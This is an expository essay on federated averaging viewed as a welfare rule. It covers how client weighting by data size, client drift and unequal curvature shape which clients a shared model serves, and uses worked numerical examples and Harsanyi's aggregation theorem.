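# Federated averaging as a welfare rule: how one shared model is chosen for clients with conflicting objectives

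## What does federated averaging do, and why does it resemble a welfare rule?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many separate owners without requiring them to hand it over. These owners, called clients, can be phones, hospitals, firms or groups of people. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting update to a central server, which merges the updates into one shared model and sends that back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which also introduced federated averaging (FedAvg), the field's standard method.

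Federated averaging was designed to train models on the text and photographs on people's phones without collecting them, because the material is private and there is a lot of it. Phone keyboards became the best-known use. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey of the field, reported that Google's Gboard and Apple's QuickType keyboards both relied on the technique, and Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, describe newer work of this kind on Gboard. A phone project typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices in each round of training, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. The other common setting has between two and a hundred organisations as clients. Medicine is the usual example, because patient records sit in many health systems that cannot easily pool them. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical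 Federated Learning*, recommends the method for such cases but lists "unexpected imbalances in model accuracy" among its risks. One shared model can serve some clients much better than others, and which ones it serves well depends partly on how the server merges the updates.

### One round of federated averaging

The server starts with some initial parameters, the numbers that define the model; call them w. Each round then goes as follows.

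1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current w.
2. Each of these clients runs gradient descent on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, works out which change in the parameters would lower the error on that batch, moves a small step that way, and goes on to the next batch. It may pass over its data several times.
3. Each client uploads the parameters it ended with.
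4. The server averages the uploads, weighting each client by the number of examples it holds. The average is the new w.

The server repeats this until the model stops improving.

To see what the procedure aims at, write F_i(w) for client i's local loss, the average error of model w over that client's n_i examples. McMahan and colleagues wanted a model with a low average error over all n examples, whoever held them. Sorting the examples by client turns that average into

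F(w) = Σ p_i F_i(w), with p_i = n_i / n.

This is the same quantity as before, written client by client. The nominal weights p_i follow from the arithmetic of pooling, so nobody had to decide how much each client should matter. Whether a client with more data should count for more is a separate question. Ten years later, *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) still gives this weighted sum as the standard objective.

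Averaging parameters matches minimising F exactly in one special case, when every client takes part and takes a single gradient step of size η using all its data. Client i ends at w − η∇F_i(w), where the gradient ∇F_i points in the direction in which the client's loss rises fastest. The weighted average of these results is w − η Σ p_i ∇F_i(w), which equals w − η∇F(w). This is a step of ordinary gradient descent on F, as if all the data were in one place.

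FedAvg differs from the special case by letting clients take many steps before they upload. Phones have slow connections and fairly fast processors, so computation takes very little time compared with communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way. But the equality above no longer holds, because each copy moves towards its own client's optimum during local training (client drift), and the average of the drifted copies may not be where descent on F would have led.

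When a loss has many separate minima, averaging two good neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two was much worse than either network when they started from different random points, but it did better than either on the full training set when they started from the same point. FedAvg relies on this second result, since every round begins from a shared w.

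### Differences that are conflicts, and differences that are not

If every client held a random sample from the same population, all the local losses would be roughly equal to F, and a model that was best for one client would be about best for all, so there would be no conflict to resolve. Real clients differ in ways that Avent and colleagues catalogue, and three of these are enough for this discussion.

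Clients may have different inputs. For example, people write the same letter with different slants, and kangaroos appear far more often in photographs from Australia than in those from elsewhere. But each input has one right answer, so a single model could in principle give every client the right answers.

Clients may also have different amounts of data. This difference is not in itself a conflict, and it is one of the main reasons to federate. Brännvall (2026), in *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics*, split a standard collection of photographs among clients in two groups. Clients with 200 images each reached 44.6% accuracy when they trained alone, while a model trained on the pooled images of everyone in the same group reached 86.3%. The amount of data starts to matter for fairness when clients conflict in some other way, because FedAvg gives more weight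 to clients with more data.

The third difference is that clients may want different answers to the same input. The next word a keyboard should suggest varies by region and person, and two readers can disagree about whether a review is favourable. In such cases, a single model has to give some clients an answer they don't want. Avent and colleagues likewise say that one global model may be appropriate when clients share the relation between inputs and answers, but that some form of personalisation "may be essential" when they do not.

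Brännvall's experiments show how much these cases can differ. In one, all clients sorted photographs into the same broad classes, but each group of clients saw different kinds of object within a class (one group might see trucks and dogs, and another cars and cats). With three groups, FedAvg reached 94.3% accuracy, against 97.9% for a separate model per group. In another experiment, two groups labelled the same handwritten digits, each using its own random reshuffling of the ten labels. FedAvg reached 49.5%, while clients that trained alone reached 98.1%. When the two groups label an image differently, one answer can be right for only one of them, so no method of merging could produce a single model that does much better unless the input indicates which client it came from. With three groups, accuracy fell to 33.2%, again about one divided by the number of groups.

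A low score for FedAvg does not prove that the clients' objectives conflict, though. Brännvall also gave each of ten groups photographs of a single class, and FedAvg's score fell to 17.2%. No group disputed another's labels, and a model that recognised all ten classes would have served every group, but averaging failed to find one.

Most real disagreements are probably milder than reshuffled labels. In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues trained one model on Danish and Norwegian registry data to predict which patients would die within a year of colorectal cancer surgery. They scored it by how often it ranked a patient who died at higher risk than one who survived.

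| Model | Danish patients | Norwegian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.805 | 0.791 |
| Danish only | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Norwegian only | 0.784 | 0.802 |

Each country's own model performs best on that country's data, but the shared model's performance is close enough that their uncertainty intervals overlap. Any conflict between the countries here is therefore small.

### Why there may be no best model

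Suppose two clients share a model with a single parameter x. Client A has the loss ½x², which is lowest at x = 0. Client B has the loss ½(x − 2)², which is lowest at x = 2. No x gives both clients a loss of zero. Between 0 and 2, increasing x lowers B's loss and raises A's, and decreasing x does the reverse.

Outside that interval, the clients' objectives do not conflict. At x = 3, A's loss is 4.5 and B's is 0.5; at x = 2, the losses are 2 and 0. Moving from 3 to 2 makes both clients better off, so it is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes some client better off and none worse off. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is a Pareto improvement on it, and the set of such models is the Pareto frontier. For A and B, the frontier is the interval from 0 to 2. *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* (Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry, 2025) surveys methods that treat each client's performance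 as a separate objective, as in this example, and notes that in general no single solution is best on every objective.

The frontier excludes bad compromises but doesn't rank the rest. The rate at which one client's loss trades against the other's varies along it. Near x = 0.5, B's loss falls by three units for every unit added to A's, while near x = 1.5, lowering B's loss by one unit adds three to A's. Choosing a model therefore requires deciding which of these trades are worth making.

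Such trade-offs can arise even when clients agree about the right answers. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that accuracy itself is often the scarce resource, and that the amount available to share depends on the class of models the designer allows. A very simple model may have to fit one client's cases at the expense of another's even though a richer model could fit both.

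### Three rules for choosing a point on the frontier

Welfare economics has several rules for this choice, which rank the possible outcomes by the utilities of everyone concerned. If client i's utility is its negative loss, u_i = −F_i, three of these rules are as follows.

- The utilitarian rule picks the model with the highest weighted sum of utilities: maximise Σ p_i u_i(w).
- The egalitarian rule picks the model that is best for the worst-off client: maximise min_i u_i(w), or equivalently minimise the largest loss.
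- The Nash rule picks the model with the highest product of utilities: maximise Π u_i(w)^(p_i). A product makes sense only for positive numbers, so utility here becomes u_i = M − F_i, where M is some number larger than any loss under consideration.

With equal weights the p_i drop out, and a small example shows that the rules can select different models. Suppose one model gives two clients losses of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.6. The utilitarian rule selects the uneven model because its total loss is 0.7 rather than 1. The egalitarian rule selects the even model because its worst loss is 0.5 rather than 0.6. With M = 1, the Nash rule compares products of 0.25 for the even model and 0.36 for the uneven one, so it selects the uneven model. With M = 0.62, the products become 0.0144 and 0.0104, and it selects the even model. Changing M adds the same constant to every client's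 utility, which can change the Nash rule's selection but doesn't affect the other two rules.

Minimising FedAvg's objective, Σ p_i F_i, is the same as maximising Σ p_i u_i, a weighted sum of the clients' utilities like the one in the utilitarian rule. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) matches FedAvg with utilitarianism, and matches agnostic federated learning, a 2019 method that minimises the worst client's loss, with egalitarianism. It then proposes a third method, PropFair, as the counterpart of the Nash rule. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) derives further objectives from Rawls's theory of justice and from the idea of desert. There is no consensus on which rule is the fair one. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) counts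 seven notions of fairness in the literature, some of which concern rewards or waiting times rather than how well the model works for anyone.

McMahan and colleagues were solving an engineering problem and did not intend to take a position on justice, but I think their method still implies one. As Rosenfeld and Xu explain, an objective that optimises a plain average embodies a view of how value should be distributed, whether or not anyone meant it to.

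The main limit of the parallel is that it concerns FedAvg's objective and leaves open what the algorithm reaches. Zhang and colleagues prove that for convex losses (those with a single valley), FedAvg converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum, which grows with the differences between clients and the noise in their batches. In their experiments on image and text data, FedAvg did not always achieve the best average accuracy, even though it is supposed to do well on the average. They suspect optimisation problems.

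The choice of utility is also open to question. Clients presumably care about accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues agree that test accuracy would be the ideal measure, but it is hard to optimise, so training loss serves as a proxy. Adding up losses also assumes that a unit of loss means the same to every client. This may be nearly true for two phones running the same keyboard, but it is a much stronger assumption for two hospitals with different patients.

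### Three clients and one parameter

We need a third client in the earlier example to distinguish the rules. The model still has one parameter, x, and each client's loss is half the squared distance between x and that client's target value.

| Client | Wants x = | Data points | Nominal weight | Local loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 0.6 | ½x² |
| B | 2 | 30 | 0.3 | ½(x − 2)² |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | ½(x − 10)² |

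One can think of x as the model's answer to a question that all three clients ask, so their conflict is real and more data would not resolve it. The Pareto frontier is now the whole interval from 0 to 10. A neural network may have millions of parameters and a loss with many local minima, but this example is simple enough that we can work out every quantity by hand.

Suppose FedAvg runs one round from x = 4, and each client takes a single local step of size 0.1. The gradients are 4 for A, 2 for B and −6 for C, so the clients upload 3.6, 3.8 and 4.6. The server computes 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.3 × 3.8 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 3.76. A's loss falls from 8 to about 7.1 and B's from 2 to about 1.5, while C's rises from 18 to about 19.5. C was already the worst-off client and its local step increased x, but it has only a tenth of the weight.

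A server following the egalitarian rule would have moved x to the right from the same starting point, without using the data counts of 60, 30 and 10. The utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules each lead to a different x.

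## Whose welfare counts when clients are weighted by data size?

Client C fared badly in that round because it holds only 10 of the 100 data points. With the nominal weights p_i = n_i/n, FedAvg's objective is the average error over the pooled data, so every data point counts equally and each client counts in proportion to how many it holds.

With the squared losses of the example, the best x is the weighted mean of the clients' targets, 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.6. If every client counts equally, the best x is the plain mean, 4. A server could also weight each client by the number of people it represents. Suppose A and B are clinics with 1,000 patients each, and C is a hospital with 3,000 patients but few digital records. The weights become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the best x is 6.4.

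| Weights | Best x | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By data | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 35.28 |
| Equal per client | 4 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| By people | 6.4 | 20.48 | 9.68 | 6.48 |

All three models lie on the Pareto frontier, and each has the lowest average loss by its own way of counting. Per data point, the average loss is 4.32 at x = 1.6 and 7.2 at x = 4. Per client, it is 12.2 at x = 1.6 and 9.3 at x = 4. So it is not enough to say that FedAvg aims at the lowest average loss, because the answer depends on what the average is taken over. (These are also only nominal weights: a client that takes more local steps than the others can end up with more effective weight than its data give it.)

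The comparison with voting is loose because, under squared loss, a minority still pulls the result towards itself. Without C, the best x under data weights would be 0.67 rather than 1.6. If each client's loss were instead its distance from the target, the best x would be 0, A's target, because A holds a majority of the data.

Counting clients has a weakness that the other two methods lack, because its result depends on how the data is split into clients. If C registered as two clients with five data points each, equal weights would move x from 4 to 5.5, although nobody's data or wishes had changed. Data weights would leave x at 1.6, but they give clients a reason to overstate how much data they hold.

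### What Harsanyi's theorem supports

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. It would settle the choice between these three models if it also fixed the weights. His 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considers lotteries, which here are chances of getting one model or another, such as a coin toss between x = 0 and x = 10. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states Harsanyi's theorem with three assumptions.

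1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for a given individual obeys expected utility theory. That is, each outcome has a utility number, and one lottery is better than another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher.
2. The overall ranking, which here is the server's, obeys the same theory.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the Pareto principle applied to lotteries.)

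The overall ranking is therefore determined by a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but later authors have proved the result in several ways.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a derivation that needs very little mathematics. Take two clients and scale each one's utility from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Write W(a, b) for the overall value when the first client gets utility a and the second gets b, and set W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. The first toss gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Each client faces the same chances either way, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good overall. Expected utility theory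 then gives

½W(a, b) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b),

and so W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). To the first client, a utility of a for certain is worth the same as a probability a of its best outcome, which means that W(a, 0) = a·W(1, 0). The same holds for the second client, and the result is

W(a, b) = a·W(1, 0) + b·W(0, 1).

The weights are W(1, 0) and W(0, 1). Each measures how good it is overall for one client to get its best outcome while the other gets its worst. The three assumptions don't determine how large these numbers are, so the theorem supports a weighted sum but no particular choice of weights.

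The weights also depend on the units of utility. Multiplying C's utility by ten and dividing C's weight by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, so "equal weights" is meaningful only once a common scale is fixed. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about Harsanyi's theorem in general. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The principle presupposes that well-being is comparable between individuals.

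Data weights fail this impartiality test if the individuals are clients. At x = 1.6, swapping A's loss with C's would raise the data-weighted average from 4.32 to 21.32. Data weights would pass if the individuals were data points, but a photograph or a blood test has no welfare of its own. If the individuals are people, impartiality leads to weighting each client by its number of people.

The weights may not be unique. According to *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018), they are unique if, for each individual, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that individual has a preference. The three-client example fails this condition because, apart from a constant, C's utility equals five times B's minus four times A's, so C is indifferent whenever A and B both are. Weights of 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and zero for C therefore rank every model exactly as the data weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1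 do, and also lead to x = 1.6. This happens because three clients with similar losses share a single parameter, and a richer model would usually prevent it. Still, the example shows that a weight of 0.1 need not give a client any influence that it would lack with a weight of zero.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to training losses, because its utilities encode attitudes to risk and a training loss does not. A hospital might prefer a guaranteed loss of 2 to an even chance of 0 or 4. Its utility then differs from the negative of its loss. It is perhaps the negative of the square of its loss, and under the theorem the server would add up that quantity. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a related objection, that Harsanyi's utilities need not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free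 to supply one. I don't think this reply helps with training loss, which already has a precise definition unrelated to risk.

The assumptions can also be disputed. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem fails when individuals assign their own subjective probabilities to events. An egalitarian can also reject the comparison of coin tosses. If a = b, the first toss always leaves the two clients equally well off, while the second always leaves one worse off than the other. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake will prefer the first, although neither client has a reason to.

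### The statistical case for counting data

Data weights have a justification that owes nothing to welfare economics. Suppose that all clients want to estimate the same quantity and that each averages its own noisy observations. If the server gives client i's estimate the weight v_i, the variance of the merged estimate is

μ Σ v_i²/n_i,

where μ is the variance of a single observation. This is smallest when v_i = n_i/n, where it equals μ/n. For clients with 60, 30 and 10 observations, data weights give μ/100, and equal weights give μ/60. Equal weighting would thus throw away as much information as 40 of the 100 observations contain.

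The same sum appears in a bound by Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. They also compared the two weightings in an experiment. In one version the server drew clients for each round with probability proportional to their data, and in the other it drew them with equal probability. They used four datasets:

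- a synthetic classification task with 100 clients
- readings from 23 sensors, which the model uses to tell two types of vehicle apart
- tweets from 1,101 accounts, which the model classifies as positive or negative
- the lines of 31 speaking roles in Shakespeare, where the model predicts the next character

The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the tenth of clients that the model served worst.

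| Dataset | Mean examples per client | Data weights, training data | Data weights, new data | Equal weights, training data | Equal weights, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 127 | 23.6 | 18.8 | 42.6 | 30.0 |
| Vehicle | 1,899 | 49.5 | 43.0 | 46.6 | 45.4 |
| Tweets | 53 | 36.9 | 15.9 | 42.2 | 21.1 |
| Shakespeare | 3,749 | 46.4 | 39.7 | 54.1 | 41.0 |

Li and colleagues suspect that equal weighting overfits clients with very few data points, meaning that the model learns quirks of their few examples that do not carry over to new ones. Two of the datasets fit this account well. The advantage of equal weights falls from 19 percentage points in training to 11 on new data for the synthetic dataset, and from about 8 to 1 for Shakespeare. The Shakespeare roles differ enormously in length, so some have far fewer examples than the mean suggests. The vehicle sensors all have plenty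 of data, and equal weighting shows almost no drop from training to new data on them. The tweets fit less well, since the drop is about 21 points under either weighting.

Despite the overfitting, the worst-served clients did at least as well on new data under equal weights as under data weights on all four datasets, although the difference on Shakespeare is smaller than the variation between runs. Average accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points in either direction. Li and colleagues report the overfitting mainly to explain why their own method, which reduces a client's weight as its loss falls, did better still on new data. The figures for tweets deserve some caution because Li and colleagues set aside only a tenth of each client's data for testing. That is about five tweets for an average account, so luck alone will put some accounts near the bottom.

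### What the amount of data reflects

The statistical argument takes the amounts of data as given, but they depend on who owns which device, how people use it and when it is available. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) question why the pooled data should be the target, since the model's eventual users may look quite different. In their example, a server has access to many expensive phones and few cheap ones. Software engineers and other technical users make up 70% of the owners of the expensive phones but only 5% of the owners of the cheap ones. If most phones in the wider world are cheap, a model trained on the pooled data will suit the wrong population.

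Suppose expensive phones supply 90% of the training data but make up 20% of the phones in use. Technical users then account for about 64% of the data but 18% of the users. More data of the same kind would reduce the noise in the model without changing these shares.

Mohri and colleagues add that a phone's participation depends on whether it is charging and connected to the internet, which affects whether its owner counts and how much. *Fairness in Federated Learning*, a review of 121 papers by Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, describes a similar effect from deadlines. In the usual scheme, the server discards late updates, so clients with slow connections or old hardware drop out of the average. Taik and colleagues also argue that dataset size is a poor measure of contribution, because much of a large dataset may be redundant, while a small one may cover cases that no other client has.

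### How unequal the errors can get

Data weights thus reduce noise, but they also pull the model towards the clients with the most data. Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, analyse a model simple enough to show both effects in one formula. Each client j wants to estimate its own true mean from n_j noisy samples. The noise in a single sample has variance μ_e on average, and the true means themselves vary between clients with variance σ². The server averages the clients' estimates in proportion to their data. With N samples in total, client j's expected squared error is

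err_j = μ_e/N + σ² · [Σ_{i≠j} n_i² + (Σ_{i≠j} n_i)²] / N².

The first term is the noise, which is the same for everyone and falls as clients pool more samples. The second is the error added for client j because the other clients have different means, and it shrinks as j's share of the data grows. With two clients, it is 2σ² times the square of the other client's share, so the client with less data always has the higher error.

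Donahue and Kleinberg analyze a case where a client with 6 samples joins a larger client, with μ_e = 10 and σ² = 1.

| Larger client's samples | Error of smaller client | Error of larger client | Ratio of errors | Upper bound on ratio | Ratio of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.57 | 0.491 | 3.19 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 40 | 1.73 | 0.251 | 6.89 | 9 | 6.67 |

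The smaller client does worse as its partner brings more data. Alone, it would have an error of 10/6, or 1.67, so it gains from a partner with 20 samples, breaks even with one that has 30 and loses with one that has 40. In the last case, the larger client would also do slightly better alone, with an error of 0.250, so neither has a reason to stay.

The upper bound in the table comes from a general theorem. If no client has more than c · μ_e/σ² samples, the ratio between any two clients' errors is at most 2c + 1. Here μ_e/σ² is 10, so a largest client with 20, 30 or 40 samples corresponds to c = 2, 3 or 4. The worst case occurs when the smaller client contributes almost nothing to the merged estimate, which is then nearly the larger client's own. If the larger client has n_l samples, its error is about μ_e/n_l. The smaller client's error is higher by 2σ² because the two true means differ.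 Dividing the smaller client's error by the larger client's gives 1 + 2σ²n_l/μ_e, which is 2c + 1 when n_l is at its limit. Ratios can come arbitrarily close to this value, so the bound is tight. Because the bound grows linearly with the largest client's sample count, it guarantees similar errors only when that client is fairly small.

In the same model, equal weights give clients with 6 and 30 samples an error of 1.0 each. Compared with FedAvg, the smaller client's error falls from 1.67 and the larger client's triples from 0.333, so the average stays at 1.0. Weights of one third and two thirds lower the average to 0.89, with errors of 1.22 and 0.56. So even if both clients' errors matter equally, the client with more data should get more weight, though less than FedAvg gives it. Weighting by n_i/n conflates how reliable a client's estimate is with how much its error matters.

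These results depend on a simple setting, the estimation of means, although they carry over to linear regression when clients have many more samples than the model has parameters. The errors are also averages over many possible sets of true means, whereas the targets in the three-client example are fixed. C does badly there mainly because its target is far from the others.

### When more data should earn a better model

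Whether unequal errors are unfair depends on why the clients have unequal data. In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, a hospital has less data than another because it has fewer resources, perhaps as a result of past discrimination. Because the difference is outside its control, it is reasonable to aim for about the same error at both hospitals. In their other example, the hospitals have similar resources, but one has spent much more of its budget on collecting good data. Equal errors would not reward that effort, so Donahue and Kleinberg suggest proportional error, where a hospital with c times as much data gets 1/c times the error.

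In the table above, data weights produce errors that are close to proportional. The client with 6 samples has 3.19 times the error of the client with 20, which has 3.33 times as much data. Donahue and Kleinberg also prove that as long as no client would do better alone, the smaller client's error is never more than proportional. Data weights therefore come closer to rewarding contribution than to treating clients equally, which suits the second pair of hospitals better than the first. But the server receives only the counts n_i, which are the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish effort from circumstance without more information about the hospitals.

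Taik and colleagues object to rewarding contribution even when clients differ in effort. If a hospital gets a worse model because it collected too little data, the consequences fall on its patients, who had no say in its budget. This objection seems to me strong in medicine but weaker between firms that use a model for their own business, where whoever decided how much data to collect also bears more of the consequences.

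The objection applies to equal error too, since any per-client measure can miss the people affected. Suppose one hospital has a loss of 0.29 for every patient, while another has a loss of 0.1 for 90 patients and 2.0 for the remaining 10. Both average 0.29, so there is no inequality between the hospitals. Changing the weights between hospitals does not address inequality within a hospital either, because F_i is an average over records, so a patient with twenty visits on file can count twenty times as much as a patient with one.

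To count people rather than data points, the server would need information on how many people each client represents and how the model performs for different groups among them. Taik and colleagues point out that the server typically has no access to protected attributes or to what happens after deployment. Hospitals could calculate their own breakdowns and send only the totals, but the server's operator would have to trust the figures.

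## Does federated averaging maximise the average it is said to maximise?

If every client takes one local step per round, FedAvg minimises the average loss under its nominal weights. If clients take more steps between uploads, it generally converges to a different model. That model may minimise the average loss under a different set of client weights that nobody chose. In some cases, it is worse for every client than another available model.

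### Client drift

In the three-client example, the best x under data weights is 1.6, so a round that starts there should end there. It does when each client takes one local step, because the weighted gradients (0.96 for A, −0.12 for B and −0.84 for C) sum to zero.

With more steps, each client's copy moves further towards its own target. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − η, where η is the step size, or learning rate, so K steps cover a fraction 1 − (1 − η)^K of the distance. For η = 0.05 and K = 30, this fraction is 79%, and A's copy ends at 0.34, B's at 1.91 and C's at 8.20. The drift is large, but the copies' weighted average is still 1.6, because each copy has covered the same fraction of its distance and the movements cancel just as the gradients did.

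Drift therefore changes the result only when clients cover different fractions of the distance to their targets, which happens if they take different numbers of steps or if their losses curve differently.

### Unequal numbers of steps

Clients rarely take the same number of steps. In the usual scheme, each client passes over its data a fixed number of times in batches of a fixed size, so a client with six times as much data takes six times as many steps. If the server sets a time limit instead, fast devices take more steps than slow ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, worked out what this does to the objective. If client i takes τ_i steps, its effective weight is

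w_i = p_i τ_i / Σ p_j τ_j.

For losses like those in the example, this happens because τ steps with a small η cover about ητ of the distance to the target, so a client that takes twice as many steps moves the average twice as far. Wang, Liu and colleagues also prove that, for smooth non-convex losses, training with a suitably small step size approaches a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of Σ w_i F_i rather than of Σ p_i F_i. The two objectives agree if all clients take equally many steps or have identical losses. Otherwise the gap can be arbitrarily large, since it grows with the distance between the clients' optima.

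When the number of steps is proportional to the amount of data, p_i and τ_i are both proportional to n_i, so the effective weight is proportional to n_i². *FedShuffle* (Horvath, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) derives this result for clients that each hold many copies of a single data point. In the three-client example, this weighting has the following effect.

| Client | Data points | Nominal weight | Effective weight | Loss at x = 1.6 | Loss at x = 0.61 |
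|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| B | 30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| C | 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 35.28 | 44.10 |

The best x under the effective weights is 0.61 instead of 1.6. C's already small influence shrinks to almost nothing, and the data-weighted average loss rises from 4.32 to 4.81. The statistical justification for weighting by size also doesn't apply to squared weights. If all clients were estimating the same quantity, using squared weights would lose as much information as discarding 13 of the 100 observations.

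When local training has a time limit, the number of steps a client completes depends on its hardware rather than the size of its dataset. Suppose A and B each finish 20 steps before the deadline and C, on an old phone, finishes 5. C's effective weight falls from 10% to under 3%, even though its upload arrives on time and the server gives it the full nominal weight.

The squared-size result holds only for small steps. With η = 0.05 and step counts of 60, 30 and 10, A covers 95% of the distance to its target, B 79% and C 40%, and FedAvg settles at 1.03. With five passes over the data instead of one, even C gets most of the way to its target, and FedAvg settles at 1.53. More local work moves the model back towards the nominal optimum in this example because extra steps barely move a client that is already near its target. An engineer who changes the step size or the number of passes to speed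 up training also changes how much C influences the result.

Sampling also shifts the weights. When a server contacts only some of the clients in a round, it usually rescales their weights to sum to one. Horvath and colleagues show that this gives small clients more weight than their share of the data. If three clients hold 1, 2 and 3 data points and the server draws two at random, the smallest has an average weight of 19.4% instead of 16.7%, and the largest has 45% instead of 50%. When A, B and C take equal numbers of steps, the same scheme moves the average result from 1.6 to 2.03. Dividing each client's weight by its probability of selection, without rescaling, corrects this.

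When availability determines which clients take part, the server may not know each client's probability of taking part. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) gives an example with two equally important clients whose targets are 0 and 100, so the right answer is 50. If the first is available in 90% of rounds and the second in 30%, independently of each other, and the server averages whichever clients are available, the model ends up near 18 on average.

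### Unequal curvature

Even if all clients take part in every round and take the same number of steps, their losses can differ in steepness. Let client i's loss be ½a_i(x − e_i)², where e_i is its target and the curvature a_i measures how quickly its loss grows as the model moves away. A client with a large a_i has more at stake for each unit of x. In a sum of losses it should have more influence, and the best x is

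Σ p_i a_i e_i / Σ p_i a_i.

One local step moves the client's copy from x to x − ηa_i(x − e_i), which multiplies its distance from the target by 1 − ηa_i. After K steps the distance is (1 − ηa_i)^K times what it was, so the copy has covered a fraction

r_i = 1 − (1 − ηa_i)^K.

The server's average stops moving when Σ p_i r_i (x − e_i) = 0. FedAvg therefore settles at Σ p_i r_i e_i / Σ p_i r_i, with r_i in place of a_i. For K = 1, r_i = ηa_i, so the two formulas agree. As K grows, every r_i approaches 1, regardless of curvature.

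Suppose two clients have equal nominal weights and η is 0.05. One client has curvature 1 and target 0, and the other has curvature 10 and target 10.

| Local steps K | r for curvature 1 | r for curvature 10 | FedAvg's x | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 9.09 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 8.11 | 25.4 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 7.13 | 33.3 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 5.60 | 56.2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5.01 | 68.4 |

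The steep client reaches its ideal point within a few steps and stops, while the flat client keeps moving. By K = 30, the difference in steepness has little effect on the FedAvg result. In the limit, FedAvg averages the clients' ideal points, which here gives 5, and the average loss is about three times its minimum.

Someone who doubts that losses are comparable between clients might not mind this. If one hospital's loss is ten times steeper only because of the units it measures error in, averaging the ideal points removes an arbitrary advantage. But the result differs from the utilitarian one by an amount that depends on K.

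With more than one parameter, the problem goes beyond weights, because a client's loss can be much more sensitive to one parameter than to another. Suppose a model has parameters x and y. One client's ideal is (0, 0), with curvature 10 in x and 1 in y, and the other's is (10, 10), with curvature 1 in x and 10 in y. Minimising the sum of their losses gives each client close to its ideal value on the parameter that matters more to it. The result is x = 0.91 and y = 9.09, where each client has a loss of 45.5. FedAvg with 30 steps of size 0.05 settles at x = 4.40 and y = 5.60, where each has a loss of 112.4. Both clients would be better off with the first model, so FedAvg's result is not on the Pareto frontier, and no choice of client weights would make that result optimal.

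*Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (2026) attributes a different kind of unfairness to drift. It considers power producers who jointly design an insurance index, and concludes that FedAvg is "biased toward the wrong producers" because the model copies held by producers with steeper losses drift further. The example above suggests instead that steep losses already dominate the sum, and that extra local steps reduce their advantage. If the wrong producers have too much influence, the objective is at least partly responsible, and minimising it exactly would not help.

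### What the extra steps buy

Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, argue that drift is better seen as a trade-off for faster convergence than as a failure. For quadratic losses, they prove that FedAvg performs ordinary gradient descent on a substitute objective, with r_i as the curvature. Gradient descent is slow when some directions are much steeper than others, because the steepest direction limits the step size and the flattest then takes many steps. In the first two-client example, the ratio of curvatures is 10. After 30 local steps, the ratio of the r_i is 1.27, so the server needs far fewer rounds to converge, although it converges to a worse point. With unlimited local steps, it needs only one round.

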